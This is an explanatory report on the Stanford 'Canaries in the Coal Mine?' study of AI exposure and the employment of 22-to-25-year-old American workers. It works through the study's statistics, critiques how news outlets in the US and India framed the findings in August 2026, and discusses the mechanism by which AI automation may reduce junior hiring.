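# Reactions to the Stanford study of AI and entry-level employment, August 2026

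## What the Stanford study measured and what the 13% figure means

In August 2025 three Stanford economists published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper on American employment since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to artificial intelligence had fallen 13% relative to employment of people the same age in the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations had held steady. The title refers to the birds that miners took underground because gas overcame them first, and suggests that AI might likewise affect the youngest workers first.

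The 13% figure was still circulating a year later, when the researchers issued a revision dated 12 August 2026 with a new headline figure of 19%. Neither figure is a count of lost jobs, and because they are different statistics, comparing them does not show that the damage has grown by almost half.

Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and has long studied how information technology affects productivity. Bharat Chandar is a labor economist at the Lab, and Ruyu Chen is a research scientist there who studies how firms adopt new technology. Their data come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* discloses that ADP also supports the Lab as a corporate affiliate and may review the paper to keep confidential information out of it. The raw records are proprietary, so outsiders cannot simply rerun the analysis,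 but the Lab publishes the occupation-level results behind the charts and updates them monthly.

### The payroll records

ADP's clients employ more than 26 million people in the US. The economists kept only firms with payroll records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and within those firms only full-time workers under 70 with positive earnings. That left between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Using the same firms throughout prevents a company's switch to or from ADP from being counted as hiring or firing. But it also means that the main analysis leaves out firms that opened or closed during that period.

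Each record carries a year of birth, base pay and, usually, a job title. ADP's researchers match more than 7,000 standardized titles to the government's list of occupations. About 30% of the sample has no title, and for the August 2026 revision the authors began filling those blanks with the occupation the same worker held at another date. Among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment in June 2026 was 12% below its November 2022 level with the blanks filled, and 8% below with the untitled records left out. The authors conclude that filling the blanks does not drive their findings. Employment fell either way, but the size of the fall depends on how the untitled records are handled.

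The sample is also not representative of the American economy. It has too many large firms, too much manufacturing and wholesale trade, too few shops and restaurants, and a larger share of highly exposed occupations than government surveys find. Its total employment grew 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% growth in national nonfarm payrolls. Its advantages are size and speed. The government's monthly household survey reaches too few people to reliably count, say, 23-year-old accountants.

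### Which jobs count as exposed

In the July slides *AI and Labor Market Trends*, Chandar (2026) reduces exposure to two questions: which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them. The Stanford economists' main measure of exposure comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues. Eloundou's team started from O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. For each task, they had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rate whether access to such a model could cut the time needed by at least half with no loss of quality, and they checked the ratings against human ones. In the version the Stanford economists use, a task counts fully if the language model alone could save that much time, and half if it would need extra software built around it. An occupation's score adds up the ratings of its tasks.

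Brynjolfsson and his co-authors then sort occupations by score into five groups, or exposure quintiles. The most exposed group includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers, receptionists and human resources specialists. One step down come sales managers, lawyers, financial analysts and graphic designers. Registered nurses, truck drivers and schoolteachers sit in the middle. The two least exposed groups take in cooks, cashiers, electricians, warehouse laborers, cleaners and plumbers. (The largest single occupation in the most exposed group, by ADP's count, is chief executives, which is a fair reminder that "exposed" does not mean "about to be replaced".)

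The groups contain similar numbers of occupations but different numbers of people. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly tracker, which follows the same method, the most exposed fifth of occupations held 38.3% of employment in the sample in November 2022, and the least exposed fifth held 6.4%.

A high score means that a language model could do much of the work in an occupation, whether or not any employer has bought one. ADP removes firms' identities from the records, so the economists cannot link a payroll to the firm's use of AI. In the main analysis, an insurer that has banned chatbots looks the same as one that uses them to process claims.

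### Why ages 22 to 25

The study uses age as a proxy for experience. People typically finish a four-year degree at about 22, and exposed jobs are more likely than others to require one, so a larger share of exposed workers first enter the labor market at 22 or later. For an accountant or a programmer, the years from 22 to 25 usually cover the first job. Age is a less accurate proxy for other workers. A 24-year-old warehouse worker may have six years of experience, while a 31-year-old who has just moved into software is at entry level but too old to be counted that way.

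Early-career workers are a small group, making up 7.4% of employment in the Lab's sample in November 2022, and everyone in the group ages out of it within four years, on turning 26. If employers stop hiring new graduates, the number of early-career workers therefore falls even if nobody loses a job.

### Two statistics under one title

| Version | Payroll data up to | Headline figure | What it compares |
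|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most exposed fifth with least exposed fifth, adjusted for firm-level shocks |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Most exposed fifth with least exposed fifth, adjusted for firm-level shocks |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Top two fifths with bottom three, no adjustment |

The 13% and the 16% come from a regression the economists used to compare employment inside each firm, month by month. They tested whether early-career employment in the most exposed occupations had shrunk relative to early-career employment in the least exposed ones. They made the comparison within firms because national totals can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. If banks had a bad year and cut hiring across the board, for example, national employment of young workers in exposed occupations would drop, because banks employ many of them. In the within-firm comparison,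 a downturn that affects all of a firm's staff equally cancels out.

Written as a formula, early-career employment at firm *f*, in exposure group *q*, in month *t*, is modeled as

exp( *a*(*f*,*t*) + *b*(*f*,*q*) + *g*(*q*,*t*) )

The first term absorbs anything that affects the whole firm in that month, and the second accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs. The remaining term, *g*, measures how each exposure group moves relative to the least exposed one, and it produces the headline figure. The method is limited because *g* also includes any shock unrelated to AI that hits only some occupations within a firm.

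With this method, the November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) put the relative decline at 15 log points. A log point is close to one percent for small changes, but the two differ more as changes grow. A decline of 15 log points leaves exp(−0.15), or 86%, of the starting level, which is a fall of 14%. The 16% in the abstract appears to be the same gap measured in the other direction, since exp(0.15) is 1.16 and the less exposed group had become 16% larger relative to the exposed one. The 13% in the August 2025 headline is also slightly high, because that release estimated a decline of 11.7 log points for the most exposed group, or 11%. These differences of a couple of points change nothing important, but the 13% is less exact than its repetition suggests.

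When the first version of the study appeared, ADP Research, the payroll company's research arm, reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs had fallen 6% between late 2022 and July 2025. The 13% figure is larger because it measures the decline relative to a comparison group and adjusts for firms, so it is not the share of jobs lost.

For the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adopted a simpler headline measure, which they say requires no modeling choices. They add up early-career employment across all firms in the sample, once for the two most exposed quintiles and once for the other three. The "kept-pace gap" is how far the first total falls below the level it would have reached had it grown at the same rate as the second. Unlike the measure behind the 13% figure, it has no firm-level adjustment, and the groups it compares are wider. They put the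 gap at 15% with data to July 2025 and 19% with data to June 2026, a like-for-like increase of four percentage points over eleven months. The comparison "from 13% to 19%" mixes the old measure with the new one.

The last appendix of the revision updates the original statistic by applying the August 2025 regression to the current data, with the same rules for which firms to include. The most exposed quintile shows a decline of 5.3 log points, or about 5%. The p-value is 0.26, meaning that if there were no real difference, one at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in four. The second most exposed quintile shows a statistically significant decline of 12.8 log points, slightly larger than the 10.5 estimated a year earlier. Under looser rules for including firms, both quintiles show significant declines, of 6.8 and 11.3 log points.

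The authors link the change to their improved handling of occupation codes, to which the within-firm estimates turned out to be sensitive. In the summary published alongside the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), they repeat the point briefly and grant that it raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI has caused. The result for the second quintile means it would be wrong to conclude that the effect has vanished. But anyone who still quotes the 13% is quoting an estimate that the authors can no longer reproduce for the most exposed jobs when they apply the same method to newer and cleaner data.

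### The 19%, worked through

Set early-career employment in November 2022 at 100 for both groups. By June 2026 the two most exposed quintiles had gone down to about 89 and the three less exposed quintiles had gone up to about 110. Three different numbers come out of that:

- The fall in exposed employment is 100 − 89, or 11%.
- The difference between the two groups is 110 − 89, or 21 percentage points.
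- The kept-pace gap is 1 − 89/110, or 19%.

For every 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there are now 890. There would be 1,100 if their number had grown at the same rate as that of their less exposed peers. The shortfall is 210 workers, or 19% of the 1,100, but only 110 of those represent jobs that once existed, while the other 100 represent growth that didn't happen.

A 19% gap can therefore arise without any decline in employment. If employment in exposed jobs had stayed at 100 while employment in less exposed jobs rose to 123.5, the gap would still be 19%.

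Readers will take "a drop in entry-level employment" to mean that fewer young people have jobs than before. In exposed jobs, that drop was 11%. But the phrase literally refers to entry-level employment in general, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 in the ADP sample fell 1.9%. The two most exposed quintiles held about 57% of early-career employment in November 2022, so their decline lowered the total by roughly 6 percentage points, and growth in the other 43% added back more than 4.

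The kept-pace gap is still informative, because it measures the ground young workers lost better than the 1.9% figure does. Every older age group in the sample grew over the same period, workers aged 35 to 40 by as much as 11%, so even a small decline among the youngest is a poor result. Openings for electricians also do little for a young person who hoped to become an accountant. The gap assumes, however, that young programmers and receptionists would otherwise have fared about as well as young cooks and cleaners. In support, the authors argue that whatever held back young workers did not hold back experienced ones in the same two exposed quintiles, where employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

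Occupations also varied considerably around these averages. Early-career employment rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations and in about 30% of those in the most exposed fifth.

### The six facts

The subtitle of the paper promises six facts about the recent employment effects of AI. In the August 2026 revision they are these:

1. There is no sign of widespread, economy-wide displacement. Employment in the ADP sample rose about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and about 4% in the most exposed quintile.
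2. For early-career workers in AI-exposed occupations the kept-pace gap is 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
3. The gap has widened since August 2025.
4. It comes from lower hiring and not from more departures. Young workers have become less likely to leave their firms since 2022, and the drop was no smaller in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed one, whereas a wave of layoffs would have pushed departures up.
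5. The declines are concentrated where people use AI to do a task in a worker's place. Where they use it mainly to help the worker, employment is flat or rising.
6. Base pay has hardly reacted. The records leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime and equity, though, and those weigh most in exactly the well-paid occupations that are most exposed.

The exposure scores do not distinguish the two kinds of use, so for the fifth fact the economists used the Anthropic Economic Index, in which the AI company Anthropic classifies conversations with its model, Claude. Asking Claude to convert a document to another format counts as automation, while drafting a marketing plan with it over several rounds counts as complementary use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automation use, after accounting for complementary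 use and overall use. Complementary use had no reliable relation to early-career employment. The link with automation weakens steadily with age and is close to zero for workers over 40. The economists tentatively suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice.

All six findings describe patterns and do not by themselves show what caused them. "These are descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI," Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in their summary, and Chandar put "Correlations, not causal" on a slide a month earlier. They have become more guarded since November 2025, when they called their results "early large-scale evidence" that fitted the idea of generative AI hurting entry-level workers more than others. In the 2026 abstract, they dropped that description and wrote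 instead that the pattern weakens once the comparison accounts for education, partly predates ChatGPT, and is stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

### The monthly readings

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of public trackers, the AI Economic Indicators, on 10 June 2026. One of them, the Canaries Dashboard, run with ADP Research, updates the paper's main comparisons every month, so readers no longer have to wait for a new version of the paper. At launch it covered 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022.

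ADP's chief economist, Richardson, reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of year-over-year decline. Employment of the whole age group was down 1.3%. In June, the year-over-year fall in exposed jobs was 4.3%, according to ADP Research. These figures cover twelve months and have no comparison group, so they cannot be compared with the 19%. The change from 4.3% to 3% means that early-career employment in exposed jobs was still shrinking, but more slowly.

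According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note on the new trackers, early-career employment had been shrinking by 3.8% a year in exposed occupations since November 2022 and growing by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Compounded to April 2026, where the launch sample ends, these rates amount to a fall of roughly 12% and a rise of 7%. That puts early-career employment in exposed occupations about 18% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the least exposed.

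## How news reports in August 2026 framed the finding

The August 2026 revision of the study came out in the middle of a month of news coverage. The reports all drew on the same payroll records, and often on interviews with the same economist, but they differed sharply. Some described entry-level jobs as disappearing, while others reported that researchers had looked for damage from AI and found none.

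### The Business Today article and its source

One of the most alarming headlines appeared in India on 7 August, five days before the revision. Business Today's *The AI hiring crisis* (2026) had the subtitle "Why entry-level jobs are disappearing first" and cited "new research". The article summarized a podcast interview with Brynjolfsson, McKinsey's *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, rather than a new study. In the interview, leaders of the consulting firm asked him mostly about productivity and management. He talked about disruption and shrinking employment among young workers but never used the word "crisis".

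Business Today's headline described jobs as "disappearing", but the article said that employers are increasingly redesigning jobs instead of eliminating them. Brynjolfsson's interview with McKinsey is weak support for either claim, since the headline is gloomier than what he said and the article is more cheerful. He said that managers *need* to regroup the tasks that make up a job, and the magazine mistook this advice for a description of what employers are doing. He also said that the first instinct of most managers he talks to is to replace staff, and that few leaders are learning to redesign work from end to end. The magazine softened his "a lot of jobs being destroyed" to "some jobs".

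The magazine reported that employment had first fallen by around 13% and that the decline had since widened to "16% or 17%". Both figures come from the interview, and both are given without the comparison group they are measured against. Brynjolfsson left it out himself when he told McKinsey that young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had seen "about a 13 percent drop in employment". Without that comparison, the drop by then was about 6%. Business Today then broadened the claim by writing that "employment in these occupations" had fallen, which taken literally includes workers of every age. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth rose.

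On pay, Brynjolfsson said only that wages had changed little compared with employment. The magazine inferred that companies are slowing recruitment "before making deeper changes to compensation", which suggests that pay cuts will follow, a forecast Brynjolfsson did not make.

The article also misstates the age band as 22 to 26, where the McKinsey transcript has 22 to 25. The same error had already appeared in Digital Watch's *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026), a summary of a panel that Brynjolfsson moderated at Davos in January. The extra year matters because the decline fades quickly with age. In the sample that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use to check for earlier trends, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. For workers aged 26 to 30, the difference was about 5 points, too small to distinguish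 from zero.

The magazine never told its readers that the data are American, or that the economists do not claim to have shown what caused the decline. These omissions are more serious than the slip. In the interview, Brynjolfsson urged companies to look for causal relationships in their own data because correlations are not enough, but he did not apply that warning to his own 13% figure.

### One revision, several headlines

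The revision presented six facts, and most headlines reported only one of the first two. The first was that there is no sign of widespread displacement, but the second was that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen 19% behind.

The technology site Ars Technica focused on the young workers. Slashdot, where readers submit and discuss technology news, ran an extract from the Ars Technica report under the title *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*. According to the extract, AI "seems to be causing significant entry-level job losses". It then covers most of the study, including the wider gap, the fall in hiring, the difference between automation and complementary use, and the small changes in pay. But "job losses" is misleading because the decline comes from companies hiring fewer people, and the economists avoid the word "causing". The extract also presents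 the new 19% alongside last year's 13% as though both came from the same measure.

Ars Technica made a subtler mistake in reporting that employment of exposed young workers was 19% below that of their less exposed peers, which implies that the exposed group is smaller. The 19% is the gap between the two groups' employment growth since 2022. Even after its decline, the exposed group was the larger one, with about 52% of early-career employment in the ADP sample in June 2026.

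The Washington Post's interview with Brynjolfsson, dated 19 August, emphasized his view that an AI job apocalypse was unlikely. Slashdot summarized it four days later under the title *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). The summary quotes him calling the effects on entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening" but gives no figure for them, so a reader could easily take them for a minor qualification to the good news. One Slashdot reader who had seen this post and another complained that they contradicted each other on whether there was a problem.

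On 22 August the payroll-industry site GPA published a still more comforting version, relayed from another outlet, Warp News. GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) leaves out the 19%, though it mentions that employment of the youngest workers declined where AI mainly automates tasks. Its headline is about unemployment, which the economists did not measure. ADP's records cover only people who have jobs, so they can show employment rising or falling but not how many people are looking for work. GPA also reported the sample's 6% employment growth as the figure for the whole US, where employment grew about half as much.

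Two less prominent outlets did better. The Cypriot newspaper Politis used a headline as causal as any, but Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* tells readers plainly that the findings do not prove AI is responsible. It mentions that the gap shrinks once the comparison accounts for education and that some of the trends are older than generative AI. It also compares 19% with 15%, the correct earlier figure on the same measure. (It wrongly attributes the 15% to the previous version of the paper. The economists calculated it for the revision.)

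In China, 冷眸 (2026) put both facts in one headline, *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (roughly, "Young people's predicament is more than 'harder to find work'"), for an essay on the business site Huxiu. The essay warns readers not to take 19% as the share of young people whom AI has put out of work. Unlike the English-language reports above, it also passes on the caveat that the results became more sensitive to the choice of method once the economists adjusted for each firm's overall hiring.

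| Report | Leads with | Also gives | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Today (on the interview) | Entry-level jobs disappearing | Growing decline, weaker hiring, little change in pay | Growth in overall employment, automation versus complementary use, doubt about cause |
| Slashdot, from Ars Technica | Entry-level jobs hit hardest | Wider gap, lower hiring, automation, pay | Growth in overall employment, doubt about cause |
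| Slashdot, from the Washington Post | No job apocalypse | Widening effect on entry-level jobs | The 19%, automation, pay, doubt about cause |
| GPA | No rise in unemployment | Automation, pay | The 19%, wider gap, lower hiring, doubt about cause |
| Politis | Young workers hit hardest | No economy-wide losses, wider gap, lower hiring, automation, doubt about cause | Pay |

Four of the five reports, including both the gloomy and the reassuring ones, leave out the doubt about cause. The economists have not established whether AI took the jobs, but readers of the gloomy reports will assume that it did, and readers of the reassuring ones will assume that researchers tested AI and found that it was not to blame.

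### Whether Brynjolfsson changed his mind

The phrase "now believes", which appears to be Slashdot's own, implies that Brynjolfsson changed his mind. The web address of the Post's interview contains the words "why an AI job apocalypse is unlikely", with no "now". The first sentence that Slashdot quotes from Brynjolfsson is "There is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", and the word "still" suggests that he was not announcing a change of view.

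Earlier versions of the study show that Brynjolfsson already held in 2025 the view he expressed in August 2026, that overall employment was growing while young workers' employment in AI-exposed jobs was falling. When the first version came out in August 2025, ADP Research reported in the heading of its summary that overall employment in AI-exposed jobs was up while young workers' employment was falling. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote, as part of their second key fact, that "overall employment continues to grow robustly".

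The emphasis changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the economists mentioned the growth in total employment in the same sentence as the stagnation among young workers, and their November abstract left the growth out. In 2026 the absence of widespread displacement was the first of their six facts and opened the title of the summary. The real change of position that headlines could have reported was on cause, where the economists retreated from their first abstract. In it, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) had called their evidence consistent with an "AI revolution" that was beginning to affect entry-level workers.

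Slashdot also presented a forecast as a finding when it wrote that Brynjolfsson, working with the Lab's researchers, had "determined" that an apocalypse is unlikely. In the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that they make no predictions about future effects. The forecast is Brynjolfsson's own. He expects far more capable AI by 2030 and an unemployment rate within its historical range, but in the same interview he warned against sitting back to "wait for the tsunami to hit us". He had also told McKinsey that the coming period would probably be very disruptive for a lot of people and that nobody was ready for it.

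### Whether the finding applies to India

Most of Business Today's readers look for work in India, and a link in the middle of the article led to a piece about Indian companies' hiring of "freshers", the usual Indian term for new graduates. The article did not say where the data came from, so these readers had good reason to think the 13% applied to their own prospects.

Other Indian writers made the connection openly. In July, *AI and the vanishing first job* (Pokharna, 2026) gave the most developed version. Ravi Pokharna, who directs the Pahle India Foundation, a Delhi think tank, cited the Stanford study but conceded that most of India looks safe from AI. Farming employs 43% of the workforce, construction 12%, and retail and transport 18%. He worries about the formal services through which educated young Indians have mainly moved up: software, call centers, back-office finance and the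 in-house offices that foreign companies run in India. Firms in these sectors hired graduates who were not yet productive, trained them, and moved them on to better work. Pokharna argues that AI lets the same firms produce as much with fewer beginners, so "the layoffs may not come, but the offer letters may come more slowly."

The mechanism is plausible and close to the one the Stanford economists suggest, but AI did not start the problem Pokharna describes. He puts graduate unemployment at 11.2%, against 3.1% for the whole workforce, and reports that starting pay in IT and call centers has stagnated for over a decade at 350,000 to 450,000 rupees a year. That stagnation began years before ChatGPT, which suggests that India was already producing more graduates than these employers needed. Pokharna partly acknowledges this when he calls the youth labor market fragile before AI arrived, but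 his evidence that AI has since made matters worse comes from the United States.

*From IT to construction* (2026), published by the Indian news magazine The Week on 8 August, a day after Business Today's article, gave a wider range of causes. It attributed cuts in entry-level IT jobs to automation, excessive hiring after the pandemic and a global slowdown. It also noted that fewer IT workers were leaving their jobs. That alone reduces the intake of freshers, because companies have fewer places to fill.

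Figures from the IT companies themselves fit neither a collapse nor a recovery:

- In April, the chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT company, said that it had made 25,000 offers to freshers for the fiscal year to March 2027. Any more would depend on demand, according to Malik (2026), in *TCS made 25,000 fresher offers for FY27; future hiring depends on demand*.
- In June, openings for technology jobs in India were at their lowest in 28 months, although demand for AI, cloud and cybersecurity skills held up, as told in Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026).
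- In early July, TCS recruited more than 1,500 students at a single university in a week of tests and interviews. The source is Business Today's *TCS conducts mega hiring drive at Andhra Pradesh university* (2026), published five weeks before the same magazine announced a hiring crisis.
- In late July, the ratings agency Crisil forecast that both revenue and headcount in the sector would grow slowly this fiscal year and next, as reported by Sangeetha G (2026), in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*.
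- In September, HCLTech was still hiring on campuses in large numbers and offered up to 1.8 million rupees a year for specialized skills, at least four times the usual starting pay that Pokharna gives. This comes from The New Indian Express' *HCLTech raises fresher pay for specialised skills as AI reshapes campus hiring* (2026).
- Between April and September, the five largest IT companies together added 16,055 employees, by the count in Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

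None of these numbers isolates the effect of AI. Some offers may not lead to jobs. The 16,055 figure is a net change across all ages, so graduate hiring could have fallen while experienced hiring rose, or the reverse. Experts cited in *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) warned against reading the increase as the return of steady demand, which the industry had lacked for several years.

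Weak demand is the most common explanation in this coverage, and it is not entirely separate from AI. Business Today's *TCS, Infosys, Wipro, HCL Tech* (2026), a July report on falling share prices, blamed "AI disruption and weak demand". A client that expects AI to make software cheaper may delay a contract or insist on a lower price. The Indian supplier then sees weak demand and hires fewer freshers, even if its own staff have never used AI. Its accounts would look the same if its clients' business had simply slowed.

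American payroll data cannot show whether the finding holds in other countries, and the Stanford economists are unsure how far it extends even within the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their sample with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP payroll data but 2.2 points in the survey, where the margin of error included zero. Results also vary between countries. The November 2025 version of their paper cited studies of online professional profiles that found similar declines in the US and Britain, and a study of Denmark that found hardly any effect on the pay or hours of entry-level workers.

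India adds a difficulty of its own, because so much of its IT work serves foreign companies. Suppose an American bank moves its junior analysts' work to an office in Hyderabad. American payrolls lose jobs and Indian payrolls gain them. Now suppose that the bank uses AI for work it used to buy from an Indian supplier. The lost first job is in India, and no American payroll shows it. The Stanford data are therefore compatible with AI harming Indian graduates more than American ones, less, or not at all. (The economists found a similar decline in jobs that people cannot do remotely, which makes them doubt that outsourcing explains the whole American pattern. It may still explain part of it.)

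To find out, researchers would need Indian records much like ADP's:

- They would need monthly counts of workers aged 22 to 25 by occupation, starting well before November 2022, so that they could see whether any decline was already under way.
- They would need hires and departures separately, since headcount mixes the two.
- They would need the same counts for older workers in the same occupations and for young workers in less exposed ones, for comparison.
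- They would need exposure scores based on what Indian workers do all day, because the American scores rest on a database of American job descriptions.
- They would need each company's revenue, to separate AI from weak demand.

If junior hiring in exposed roles fell faster than other hiring at companies whose revenue was still growing, that would be real evidence for Pokharna's argument. The Week's explanation would look better if junior hiring simply rose and fell with revenue.

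India's official labor force survey, the source of several of Pokharna's figures, will probably not be enough. The monthly American household survey is too small for this purpose, since it reaches between 44,000 and 51,000 employed people of all ages, while the ADP sample has at least 250,000 people a month aged 22 to 25. Pokharna asks for a real-time "labour market observatory" to supplement the Indian survey, and his case for it is strong whatever the data eventually show.

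### What "crisis" would have to mean

The phrase "AI hiring crisis" implies that AI caused a drop in hiring and that the drop is large. The economists decline to say that AI is the cause, so their numbers can be used to test only the size of the drop.

If a crisis means that young people are losing their jobs, there isn't one, since departures have fallen.

If it means that young people in general cannot find work, the evidence is against it too. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 in the sample fell by 1.9% over more than three and a half years. American unemployment figures, which cover the people missing from payrolls, are consistent with this. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026, either against earlier summers or against older graduates and young people without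 degrees. When they included graduates who want a job but do not officially count as unemployed, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher but still showed no significant increase in 2026. Recent graduates do have a harder time than other workers, with unemployment of 5.7% in June against 4.1% overall, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The gap is concerning, but it does not by itself show that conditions suddenly worsened.

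"Crisis" also suggests speed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the effect was growing by roughly half a percentage point a month. On the measure the economists adopted in August, it was growing by a little over a third of a point a month.

In one sense the word is nearly accurate. Roughly nine in ten of the early-career workers in exposed occupations in June 2026 turned 22 after ChatGPT came out, so the 11% fall is a difference between one generation of beginners and the one just before it. The newer generation holds fewer of the jobs in accounting, programming, customer service and similar fields, while people ten or twenty years older now hold more. That is a serious loss of opportunity for someone who has just spent four years training to be an accountant, and it would justify a headline about first jobs in certain office occupations at large American companies.

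Pokharna describes India's problem as "not a conventional jobs crisis; it is a mobility crisis". This description fits the American numbers better than Business Today's does, but it is harder to prove. It would be true if the young people who can no longer get into these occupations end up in worse jobs and stay there. The Stanford economists count the jobs that exist each month at ADP's clients, so their data don't include graduates who never got one of those jobs.

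## The case that AI is closing off first jobs

Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, states this view most confidently. In June, Richardson wrote in *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications* that the Canaries Dashboard had "already shown us AI's effects on software development, customer service" and other exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson is just as sure of the pattern but more careful about the cause. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," he told Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘It’s not going away’*, a profile for Fortune. He says AI is now doing for minds what the Industrial Revolution did for muscles, and he expects this change to be bigger and ten times faster.

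The method notes for Richardson's dashboard describe the results as correlational, not causal, so her wording goes further than the dashboard can support. The better argument for her conclusion is that a plausible mechanism exists and several other datasets fit it.

### Why beginners would be affected first

Richardson's short explanation is that "AI acts from the bottom up, at the task level". Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a longer one.

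A beginner in an office spends much of the day on work that follows written rules. A new accountant, for example, matches bank statements against the books, using methods from a degree course and the firm's manual. These methods are codified knowledge, meaning that someone has written them down, and a supervisor can quickly check the result. The economists write of "checkable, process-intensive tasks that historically justified entry-level headcount". Because developers train language models on text, a model can do a good part of this work as soon as the firm buys it.

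A firm can benefit from AI without dismissing anyone. Some junior staff are promoted or leave every year, and the firm can advertise fewer of their old jobs.

An accountant with fifteen years' practice, by contrast, knows which clients tend to hide a bad quarter and when an odd entry is worth a phone call. Little of this tacit knowledge is written down, so a model has had little chance to learn it. If software prepares the routine files, the experienced accountant can review more of them, which makes experience more valuable to the firm.

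One well-known result seems to contradict this. Experiments have repeatedly found that AI raises the output of *less* experienced workers the most, which sounds like a reason to hire more of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, offer a way to reconcile the two. The Harvard economists separate three effects of AI on the demand for juniors:

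- AI takes over some junior tasks completely, so firms need fewer juniors.
- AI speeds juniors up on the tasks that remain. If ten juniors handle a hundred files a day and AI makes each of them 25% faster, eight can do the same work.
- Juniors who have become more capable can take on tasks that used to go to senior staff, so firms need more juniors.

Only the last effect helps beginners, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of it. They used a language model to match job advertisements to standard lists of tasks. At firms that had adopted AI, the tasks most exposed to it became less common in junior advertisements after 2023, and senior tasks did not measurably move into those advertisements.

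The example assumes that the firm still has only a hundred files to handle. If AI makes accounting cheaper and clients buy much more of it, the firm may need all ten juniors or even more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending on how strongly demand responds. So the mechanism explains why junior employment would fall relative to senior employment, but the number of juniors wouldn't necessarily fall.

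### What people use AI for

Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard their results on automation and complementary use as their most direct evidence for the mechanism. The Anthropic Economic Index's measures of automation, complementary and overall use of Claude overlap, since occupations with more automation also tend to have more use overall. The economists therefore put all three in one regression, so each estimate describes what is associated with more of one kind of use when the other two are held constant.

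The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 associated with one standard deviation more of each kind of use. Asterisks mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Age | Automation, March 2025 usage data | Automation, later usage data | Complementary use, March 2025 usage data | Complementary use, later usage data |
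|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | −8.4* | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | −4.1* | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8* | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4* | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4* |

The automation result is strong. The estimate for the youngest workers is more than five times its standard error, hardly changes with newer usage data, and shrinks with age, as the mechanism predicts. There is no obvious reason why a general slump in office work would affect jobs where people hand tasks to Claude differently from jobs where they work through tasks with it.

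The evidence that employment grows where AI complements workers is weaker than people often say. Richardson writes that "we see employment growth" in the occupations and career stages where AI amplifies human abilities. That is fair for workers over 40, though the effect is small. For workers aged 22 to 25, the estimates are close to zero, some positive and some negative.

The usage data are also limited because Anthropic sorts conversations by task without knowing who is typing. A student who asks Claude to write a program adds to the automation score for software developers, even if no software company has changed how it works. The index measures what people delegate to one company's model, so the economists have to assume that employers delegate much the same things.

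### Scoring jobs by kind of knowledge

The argument about codified and tacit knowledge requires measuring how much of each a job needs, and no official statistic does this. In the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe an index that bases codified knowledge on required education and tacit knowledge on required experience and on-the-job training, with additions from the O*NET database.

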